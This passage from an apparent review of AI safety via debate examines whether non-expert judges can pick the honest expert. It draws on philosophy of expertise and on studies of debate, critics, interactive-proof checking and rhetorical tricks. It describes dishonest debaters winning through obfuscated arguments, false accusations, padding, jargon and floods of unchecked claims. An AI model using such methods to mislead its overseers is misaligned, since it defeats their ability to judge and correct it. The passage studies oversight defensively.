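Robust arguments can tolerate a few scattered errors by the judge, but not the same error repeated many times. Suppose that 49 of the 99 papers support Alice's claim, and that another 17 seem to support it but use a statistical test that the judge doesn't realise is faulty. Alice says that 66 papers support her claim, which makes her argument robust enough to pass Bob's first check. Whichever paper he then picks, the judge will agree with her.

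## How a non-expert can tell which expert is right

No matter how well a protocol narrows the dispute, the judge still has to settle the last question. For example, one capable system might say that a cited paper used a faulty statistical test, while another says that it didn't. Premise 3 is that the judge can tell a real flaw from a false accusation. Hidden-evidence experiments barely test this premise, because their judges can usually understand a passage once a debater quotes it. The premise matters most when the judge has all the evidence but can't work out what follows from it. Philosophers and legal scholars studied this situation long before AI debate, and many of them were pessimistic.

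### A novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them, and no time to become an expert. Goldman asks what could justify trusting one expert more than the other, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
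- agreement from other experts
- credentials, and other experts' assessments of the two
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice can use the experts' arguments directly or indirectly. Using an argument directly means believing its conclusion because one has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support it. Novices can rarely do this, because much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't determine. Novices are also poorly equipped to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, which the other expert will usually dispute.

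A novice can use a debate indirectly by drawing conclusions from how the exchange went. If one expert rebuts all of the other's evidence and the other never rebuts anything, the novice can reasonably suspect that the first expert knows more, even without being able to tell whether the rebuttals are sound. Goldman considers this a fallible sign, and quick, smooth answers a much weaker one, since a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much. Even counting rebuttals takes some understanding, because the novice has to distinguish real rebuttals from replies that only sound like them.

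Agreement from other experts is worth less than it seems if they all copied the same source. Let X mean that one expert endorses a claim H, and Y that a second expert does too. Hearing both should multiply the novice's odds on H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the novice starts undecided about a claim. One endorsement raises the claim's probability to 80%. A second raises it to 94% if the second expert judged independently. But if the second expert simply repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%, because the second endorsement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The probability also stays at 80% if the second expert agrees with the first only 40% of the time, as long as agreement is no more likely when the claim is true. Adding more followers of either kind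 would not change it.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing the experts' interests can't help a novice choose between them if both have something to gain.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice today can't check a prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can. Somebody whose predictions keep coming true must know something, even if the novice never learns how they make them. But a juror can't leave the courtroom to research the witnesses' past predictions.

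### When both experts are copies of one model

When the debaters are two copies of one model, a judge can't choose between them by asking Walton's questions about expertise and trustworthiness. Comparing their credentials and interests, two items on Goldman's list, fails for the same reasons. The other items on the list may still be of some use.

| Evidence | Can it separate two copies of one model? |
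|---|---|
| Arguments | Yes, if the judge can assess some of what they say |
| Agreement from others | Only if the others examined the question in a different way |
| Credentials, such as test scores | No |
| Interests | No |
| Track record | No, although the record of earlier debates may help |

In Goldman's case, an unanswered rebuttal suggests that one speaker knows more. But two copies of the same model know the same things and argue equally well, so if one runs out of answers, the most likely explanation is that its side is harder to defend. This is evidence against that side's answer, but it misleads the judge when the false side is easier to defend, as with an obfuscated argument.

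Unlike a juror, a developer can stage thousands of debates on questions with known answers and count how often the side that left an objection unanswered was wrong. That record would help in judging new questions that resemble the old ones, at least until further training taught the debaters to exploit whatever pattern the judge relied on.

Asking more copies of a model for their opinion adds little if they all make the same mistakes. A copy that checks an existing answer may do better than one that produces its own. Suppose a checking copy endorses 90% of the right answers it sees and 50% of the wrong ones. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.8, which would raise a novice's confidence from 80% to about 88%. Goldman allows for this when he says that a second expert adds evidence by going through the first one's reasons and looking for objections. The second opinion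 is useful if it would have been different had the claim been false, and this can be true when both opinions come from copies of the same model.

### Brewer's coin toss

Courts have worried for over a century about how jurors can tell which expert is right. In 1901 the American judge Learned Hand asked how they could choose between statements that each rest on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own" (quoted in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*). Hand added that if jurors were competent to choose, nobody would need the expert.

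The legal scholar Scott Brewer turned this worry into a systematic argument in 1998. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, introduces it with a case adapted from one that reached the US Supreme Court. An electrician who smokes has lung cancer and blames industrial chemicals called PCBs. Two professors of medicine support his claim, citing studies of mice and a new analysis of human data. If two equally distinguished doctors had read the same studies and disagreed, a judge or juror would have to choose between them, and Brewer considers four ways they might do so.

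1. They could assess the science themselves. But they lack the training, which is why the court called experts.
2. They could look for general faults of reasoning, such as self-contradiction. Few faults in expert testimony are obvious enough for a layperson to spot, especially in statistics.
3. They could go by the witnesses' manner. A persuasive manner has no particular connection with being right.
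4. They could compare credentials. They would then need to know which credentials deserve trust, and in many cases the two sides' credentials are about equal.

Brewer concludes that when sincere experts with similar credentials disagree, a non-expert "will on average do no better" than by tossing a coin. He also thinks a verdict reached this way is illegitimate even when it is correct, just as it would be wrong for a court to toss a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red.

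If Brewer is right about courts, the problem looks worse in AI debate. Copies of a model are as evenly matched as experts can be, and in many debates the rules require one copy to defend an answer it might not give if asked directly.

Brewer would give the decision to someone with both legal authority and scientific training. Dillon objects that no judge can be an expert in every science that comes to court, and proposes that courts employ staff scientists, who would decide technical questions before the trial and testify during it. This may be a good reform for courts, which can hire people who know as much as the witnesses. It offers little for scalable oversight, which has to work without a trustworthy expert because the AI system knows more than anyone available.

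Beecher-Monas (2000) is more optimistic about lay judges and gives them a five-step framework for assessing scientific evidence. The disagreement with Brewer is largely about how much a non-expert can understand. Brewer assumes a judge who can't follow the experts' reasons at all, and it follows fairly easily that such a judge can do no better than a coin toss. But a juror who doesn't know whether PCBs cause cancer can still see that a study was about mice once somebody points it out, even if the juror might never have thought to ask. Doing better than a coin toss therefore depends on whether the experts' disagreement comes down to something a non-expert can check, and debate is supposed to reduce it to that.

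### Recognising an answer one could not have found

Psychologists have studied a similar question by measuring how often a group solving a problem accepts the right answer when only one member has it. On some problems the group nearly always does, even when everyone else began with a wrong answer, a pattern researchers call "truth wins". On other problems the member with the right answer usually loses to the majority.

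Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks*, explained the difference by how demonstrable the answer is. They gave four conditions for full demonstrability:

- The group shares a system for deciding what counts as correct, such as the rules of arithmetic.
- The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
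- Members who don't have the answer understand the system well enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes it.
- The member who has the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The fewer of these conditions hold, the more supporters a correct answer needs before the group adopts it. *The more the merrier* reduces the idea to a single test of whether people who failed to solve a problem are still likely to recognise the solution. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, studies of such groups have found that the strength of the correct member's argument, not the member's confidence, predicts whether the majority will change its mind. This eases the worry that the most self-assured speaker will win, at least for problems where a proof is possible.

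A programming example illustrates the recognition condition for a debate judge. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 as its answer, goes through the list, and replaces the answer whenever it finds a larger number. A judge might read this and approve it. A critic then says, "Try −3 and −5." Neither number is larger than 0, so the program returns 0, which isn't in the list. The judge can follow this in a few seconds, even if they hadn't thought of negative numbers.

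The same judge can also reject a false accusation. If a dishonest critic says that the program returns 2 for the list 2, 7, the judge can go through the steps and get 7. Group experiments usually don't include this problem, because all the members are trying to get the right answer. In a debate, somebody may be rewarded for making a good answer look bad, so the judge needs to tell sound objections from unsound ones.

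If demonstrability is what matters, the benefit of debate should depend on two abilities of the judge.

| Could the judge find the flaw alone? | Could the judge check it once shown? | Expected benefit of debate over direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Small, because the judge rarely needs help |
| No | Yes | Large |
| No | No | None, and persuasive errors may do harm |

Debate is also likely to do more to stop judges approving wrong answers than to help them recognise right ones. A single input can show that a program is wrong, but not that it is right. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) found a similar asymmetry when it compared groups of four with four people working separately to discover a rule. The groups matched the best individual at avoiding implausible hypotheses, but only the second-best at arriving at correct ones.

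### Four judges of different strengths

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with direct judging, including on six tasks where the judge and the debaters had the same information. One task gave them a school mathematics problem and two short programs that might solve it. The others covered logical deduction, general academic knowledge, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, and questions about images. Each task had 128 questions, each with two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, played both debaters, and four models of different strengths judged the five text tasks.

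| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with direct judging |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

These results seem to roughly match the prediction. Gemma was clearly the weakest judge, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that it was too weak to benefit much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters' arguments contained little that it couldn't have worked out. Any benefit should appear with the two judges of intermediate strength, and one of them did improve. But the improvement was small, and a single result at p = 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct judging did not differ significantly.

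Kenton and colleagues found that cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either lowered accuracy or did nothing, which surprised them. They guess that a weak judge who reasons for itself pays less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. That would count against having judges check what they hear, because a judge who checks badly can do worse than one who just listens. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but gives them little practice at judging arguments, so some training as a judge might produce a larger benefit.

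Debate's effect was clearer when one debater could choose which answer to defend, as a model normally does. Kenton and colleagues called this open debate and compared it with open consultancy, where a single consultant defends its chosen answer unopposed. Judges in open consultancy mostly agreed with the consultant, whether or not it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

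That trade can lower overall accuracy. On the five text tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time. For each percentage point of accuracy that debate loses on right choices, it therefore has to gain more than 5.25 points (84 ÷ 16) on wrong ones to raise overall accuracy. The weaker judges were less accurate overall in open debate than in open consultancy. A developer might still prefer debate for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one mostly wastes an example.

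### Five pairings and one critic

Elasky and colleagues tested the case where debate should help most. They used 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test where the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. Two copies of a strong model played proposer and critic. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison was again open consultancy.

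They scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, to avoid rewarding a judge who approves everything. For the verdict "correct", precision (P) is the share of approved answers that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of correct answers that the judge approves. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). It is calculated the same way for the verdict "incorrect", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 70%. That judge's F1 is 82% for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so the macro-F1 is only 41%.

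The table shows how many points of macro-F1 debate gained over consultancy. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked something themselves, such as by working through an example.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
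| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, and the differences in the bottom two aren't. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the top row fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 the safer estimate, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. The benefits are much clearer than those Kenton and colleagues found on shared evidence, but the studies used different baselines and scoring rules, so the results can't be compared directly.

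As demonstrability predicts, the judge improved mainly by rejecting more wrong answers. In the three pairings that gained, the share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about the same share of right answers as before. A good critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule.

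Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain: the critic classifies answers better than the judge does, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them like testimony. Both conditions held in the three critic-judge pairings that gained, and neither held in the other two.

The critic must be better than the judge at checking answers, and a model can fail this requirement even if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. The debater models all had that advantage, solving 60 to 74% of the problems but classifying 76 to 91% of the answers correctly. The judge has it too, since it also only has to check. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at checking than its supposedly weaker judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge.

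The fall in checking is more worrying. gpt-oss-20B checked the answer in 82% of the reviewed transcripts when it saw only the proposer's case, but in only 31% when a critic was also present. Adding a second speaker seems to have caused the drop, perhaps because the judge now had two opinions to summarise. Carro and colleagues likewise report that weaker AI judges, unlike people, did not correct their judgments through debate.

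With only five pairings, these conditions are only a promising hypothesis. A random choice of three pairings would have a one in ten chance of matching the three that gained, and Elasky and colleagues considered more than one possible explanation, which makes a coincidental match more likely. The pairings that gained also had the most capable models and included both puzzle pairings, so model capability or the type of task could explain the gains instead. Since the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, we can't tell from the results whether either would be enough without the other. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge the small number of pairings and recommend that developers measure both conditions on their own tasks before relying on a critic.

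These results are also limited as evidence about premise 3. In the pairings that gained, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer could have done about as well by ignoring the judge and taking the critic's word. That would be risky with a critic that had learned to win by making false accusations, but these critics were free to agree with the proposer and were not trained to win debates. They erred mostly by missing flaws and seldom invented them. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker judge can make good use of a mostly honest critic, but not how well it would cope with a dishonest one.

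The same limit applies to the finding that one critique is enough. Judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who read the whole debate, and in the pairings where debate helped, the two versions led to the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. Replacing the critic with a second consultant, which used a similar amount of computing power on the programming problems, did not produce the same benefit. This suggests that the benefit came from having somebody examine the answer, and more argument added almost nothing. For labelling answers, a single critique takes much less computing power than a full debate. But a reply is most useful when the critic's accusation is false, which seldom happened here, and Elasky and colleagues point out that later rounds might still be valuable in training.

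### Accepting only what passes a check

If judges forget to check claims, the rules could require it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, proposes a method in which a claim gains credit only by passing checks that the judge carries out. Like consultancy, the method has no opposing debater.

Their example is an organiser who asks a language model for a conference schedule without conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, for instance that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. The review then goes as follows:

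1. The organiser picks a requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries.
2. The organiser compares those entries with the original records.
3. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule.
4. If it passes, the organiser adds to a running score and picks again.
5. The organiser accepts the schedule when the score reaches a threshold, and rejects it if the time for checking runs out first.

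The model can explain itself between checks, and its explanations may suggest where to look, but they don't count as evidence. In Goldman's terms, the novice decides whether to accept the model's answer based only on statements the novice can verify.

The score depends on how much a passed check proves. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let c be the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

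q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. The organiser accepts the claim only once the score reaches 1/δ, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim to at most δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bound holds whatever the model outputs and however it adapts to earlier questions.

Each additional check also makes it more likely that a true claim will fail because of human error. Suppose the organiser performs 99% of checks correctly, the model always supplies the right entries, and δ is 5%.

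| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 4 | 11 | 90% |
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 55% |

The bottom row matches a schedule that fails one of its 20 requirements. Random checks are a poor choice there, because checking the whole list would take only 20 checks. They are worthwhile when the list is very long and a false claim would fail many of its items. The protocols for avoiding obfuscated arguments also need this robustness. The 1-in-4 row is close to Li and colleagues' example of 66 supporting papers.

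Some mathematical claims have this property even though they don't look robust. To check a large matrix multiplication, A × B = C, a person can pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and if C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions about effort and fatigue, a person could reliably complete five of these checks but could not reliably complete the full multiplication with the same total effort.

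A critic who knows which sessions overlap could make the checking much faster by sending the organiser straight to them, so that one check is enough. But if the critic doesn't know, or doesn't want to say, their suggestions can waste the organiser's time on entries that are fine. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, the organiser can follow suggestions while keeping a fixed share of checks random. If half the checks on the 20-item list are random, each check still has at least a 1 in 40 chance of exposing a bad schedule, however unhelpful the suggestions are.

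The strength of the guarantee depends on q and c. For the schedule, q follows from the random draw. For a claim such as "this experiment supports the theory", nobody knows how to list all the requirements, so nobody can say how often a false claim would pass. Psychologists could measure c for simple comparisons, but Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested the method with people. They simulated it on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, with one language model defending an answer and another questioning it. The questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that the defender was told to argue for. In ordinary use, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

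## How style and prior belief sway human judges

A judge who can't check the last disputed claim, or checks it badly, will sometimes name the wrong winner. Random mistakes do limited harm, because an honest debater still wins more often than a dishonest one. Premise 4 is about systematic mistakes. If a judge favours whichever side writes more, Bob can win the case for Bali by padding his speeches, whether or not Bali is the better choice. Psychologists have two well-known accounts of when people make this kind of mistake, and their predictions differ for a judge who finds the subject too difficult.

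### Two accounts of how people weigh arguments

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model in *Communication and Persuasion* (1986), using "elaboration" to mean careful thought about a message. When people are able and motivated to think, the quality of the arguments determines whether a message persuades them. When they lack the ability or motivation, they rely more on surface cues, such as the speaker's reputation or the length of the message.

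In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a demanding final exam. Some students heard that it would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years. The first group, who might have to sit the exam, responded mainly to the strength of the arguments for it. The second group responded mainly to the supposed source, either a prestigious commission or a high-school class. In a 1984 experiment, students with nothing at stake agreed more after reading nine arguments than after reading three, even when the arguments were weak.

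Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more optimistic about audiences. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, which makes us biased and lazy when we look for reasons to support our own views, but fairly demanding when we assess other people's reasons. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in 2016 by having people solve logic problems and explain their answers. They later assessed explanations presented as someone else's, some of which were their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it was wrong.

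A debate judge has written neither side's case, so on Mercier and Sperber's account the judge is well placed to assess both. But people test what they hear against what they already believe, and they are much less strict with arguments for a conclusion they like. The two accounts make these predictions:

| Judge | Elaboration likelihood model | Mercier and Sperber |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the arguments, has no opinion | Goes by their quality | Goes by their quality |
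| Follows the arguments, has a firm opinion | Thinks hard, but perhaps in one direction | Is stricter with the opposing case, though a good argument can still win |
| Can't follow the arguments, has no opinion | Goes by surface cues | Is hard to convince either way |
| Can't follow the arguments, has a firm opinion | Goes by surface cues or the opinion | Keeps the opinion |

Paying judges for correct verdicts should motivate them, but it can't give them an ability they lack. The model therefore predicts that style will sway judges who can't evaluate the arguments, however hard they try. Mercier and Sperber's account suggests that judges' existing beliefs are a bigger problem than style.

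### Four rhetorical tricks

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested the effect of style using four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the story. Each debater set out some facts, made its accusation, and then rebutted the other side. The debaters could interpret the evidence as they liked but were told not to invent any.

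The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal, using one of four tricks:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps using its opening facts as the frame for everything that follows.
- Verbosity: the debater uses many more words than it needs and adds another supporting reason.
- Fallacies: the debater relies on a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false dilemma.
- Jargon: the debater uses technical or legal-sounding language.

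Each trick was applied to the right side in some debates and to the wrong side in others. Including the unaltered versions, there were 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a small bonus if they picked the culprit.

| Side using a trick | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

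The first speaker's share of verdicts was about 17 percentage points higher when the first speaker used the trick than when the second speaker did. Liu and colleagues report half of that gap, 8.6 points, as the average shift towards the side using the trick, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimated effects of the four tricks were similar, ranging from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. With only about 75 judges for each trick, none of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

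Compared with the unaltered debates, tricks gained the second speaker about 21 points and the first speaker none, a difference the average doesn't show. The first speaker may have had less room to improve, or the small group who judged unaltered debates may have favoured the first speaker by chance.

Liu and colleagues also tested each altered debate on six AI judges, and rewrote it unless at least one judge moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Because of this selection, the 8.6-point figure probably overstates what an ordinary use of these tricks would achieve, although a debater who practised against people might do better. The verbose version also adds an extra reason, which changes the substance as well as the style.

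More importantly, the researchers changed one side's speeches and left the opponent's as they were, so the opponent could not point out that an argument was padded or rested on a false dilemma. Debate is supposed to protect the judge through such replies. The experiment shows that style can sway a verdict when the opponent doesn't respond to it, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests.

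Few judges noticed the tricks. When asked afterwards, 55% of those who had read an altered debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% identified the side using the trick. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising the trick may have protected them, but they answered the question after giving their verdict, so they may instead have been readier to call the side they had rejected biased. Familiarity with the trick made no difference to how often judges sided with the debater using it.

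Speaking order seems to have mattered even more than the tricks, though the gap might only reflect how hard each mystery was. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But that debater always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Accuracy also varied a lot between stories, from 29% to 72% among judges who explained their verdicts.

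The judges were right only about 52% of the time, which is close to chance, and they did no better on the unaltered debates. They knew nothing about the case except what the debaters told them. The stories were hard by design, because the innocent suspect in each was the one readers on a mystery website had most often wrongly suspected. In one story, somebody steals a diamond necklace from a bedroom with a thick carpet, and the decisive clue is a set of marks left by the culprit's pointed heels. The debater arguing for the wrong suspect could point out that a colonel at the party wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the judges of this story who cited physical evidence for their verdict, 29 out of 34 were right, compared with 4 out of 16 who cited something else. But in another story, about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, so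 relying on it doesn't look like a useful general rule.

### Persuasion by volume

AI systems may not need any of these tricks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model trying to increase that agreement, and then rated it again.

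The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject, and the AI models raised it by a further 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the AI models still led by 4.1 points.

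The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Without that restriction, the models replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to reply. The models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the restriction and about 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims a group made predicted its persuasiveness very well (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants thought that partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

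This resembles Petty and Cacioppo's result with nine weak arguments, but the number of claims might persuade people in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that each claim might add a little weight, or that a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. Under the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that people form without much thought should fade faster. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The AI models' effect therefore faded no faster than the humans', which is mild evidence against the idea that people were responding only to the number of claims.

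These conversations were one-sided and about questions with no agreed answer, so they can't show how often people would choose a false answer in a debate. They suggest, though, that a debate needs a word limit. A debater can make a doubtful claim in a few seconds, but rebutting it often takes several sentences. Without a limit, a dishonest debater could make more claims than an honest opponent has time to answer. Most experiments on debate already limit the length of each turn. If the limit is too tight, the honest debater will run out of room, as in feature debate.

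### Debates about COVID-19

If Mercier and Sperber are right, a judge's existing opinions should matter more than a debater's style. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They answered, heard either a debate or a single consultant, and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

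| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The figures in the paper's summary, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are instead debate's lead over consultancy, and the 4.7 isn't statistically significant. The groups differed mainly in how they responded to a consultant. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 40% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are also warier of an AI adviser, but the study didn't test this, and the difference between the groups could be chance.

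Judges often changed their minds when a consultant argued unopposed. Consultants arguing for the truth persuaded judges who had started out wrong 75% of the time, while those arguing for a falsehood persuaded judges who had started out right 51% of the time.

However, this was a fairly weak test of prior belief. The two groups were almost equally accurate before hearing any arguments, so being a sceptic made little difference to whether someone got a particular claim wrong. Judges' confidence in their specific answers is a better measure. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held strongly.

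Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

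Carro and colleagues designed their questions so that a judge's general beliefs would usually affect the answer. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people haven't heard of or don't believe in, and wrote pairs of specific statements about each. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which restricted an existing market. The false statement is that it funded research into such flights and gave up because they weren't viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably pick the false one. About half the judges in each condition began with the false general belief.

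Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest side could mention Concorde, while the dishonest side had to argue that you can't ban something that doesn't work. The full experiment had 507 human participants. Some judged a debate alone, some heard a consultant, and some discussed the debate with other people or with two AI models before giving a final answer. The researchers also combined the answers of people who had judged the same debate separately to calculate how groups of three would have voted.

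| Condition | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

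The gain from debate in the top row is statistically significant (p = 0.028), as are the gains for both kinds of vote; the other gains are not. The 16-point improvement is encouraging, but some of it could be chance. The debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group and well below the 50% expected from guessing, and a group that had guessed unluckily would tend to improve somewhat by guessing again. With only 92 people in the group, its accuracy of 57.6% after the debate was still not clearly better than guessing.

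Guessing again doesn't explain the whole gain, though. Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If the changes had been unrelated to the truth, we would expect about 14 corrections and 9 new mistakes. After consultancy, 34 of 80 people changed their answer, 16 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Consultancy also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

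Debate helped judges with the false general belief most, although Mercier and Sperber would expect resistance from this group. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while that of judges with the true belief rose from 62% to 70%. The first group had much more room to improve, and neither change is statistically significant on its own. Judges who started with the false belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate, as they were in every other condition.

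Discussion added confidence but little or no accuracy. Voting raised accuracy by 19 points, but much of that gain comes from the low starting point. Individual judges in the combined debate and discussion sample were right 61% of the time after the debate, so a vote of three improved on them by only a few points at most. Filtering by confidence helped more. Keeping only the verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident would have raised accuracy in that sample to 74%, which supports Bowman's idea of letting judges leave doubtful cases undecided. The filter would not have worked for the detective stories, where the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

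### AI judges in the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models weaker than the debaters. Most of them already knew the answers.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

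Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. That is true of the improvement but could mislead a reader about accuracy, because all but the smallest of these models were more accurate after the debate than the people were.

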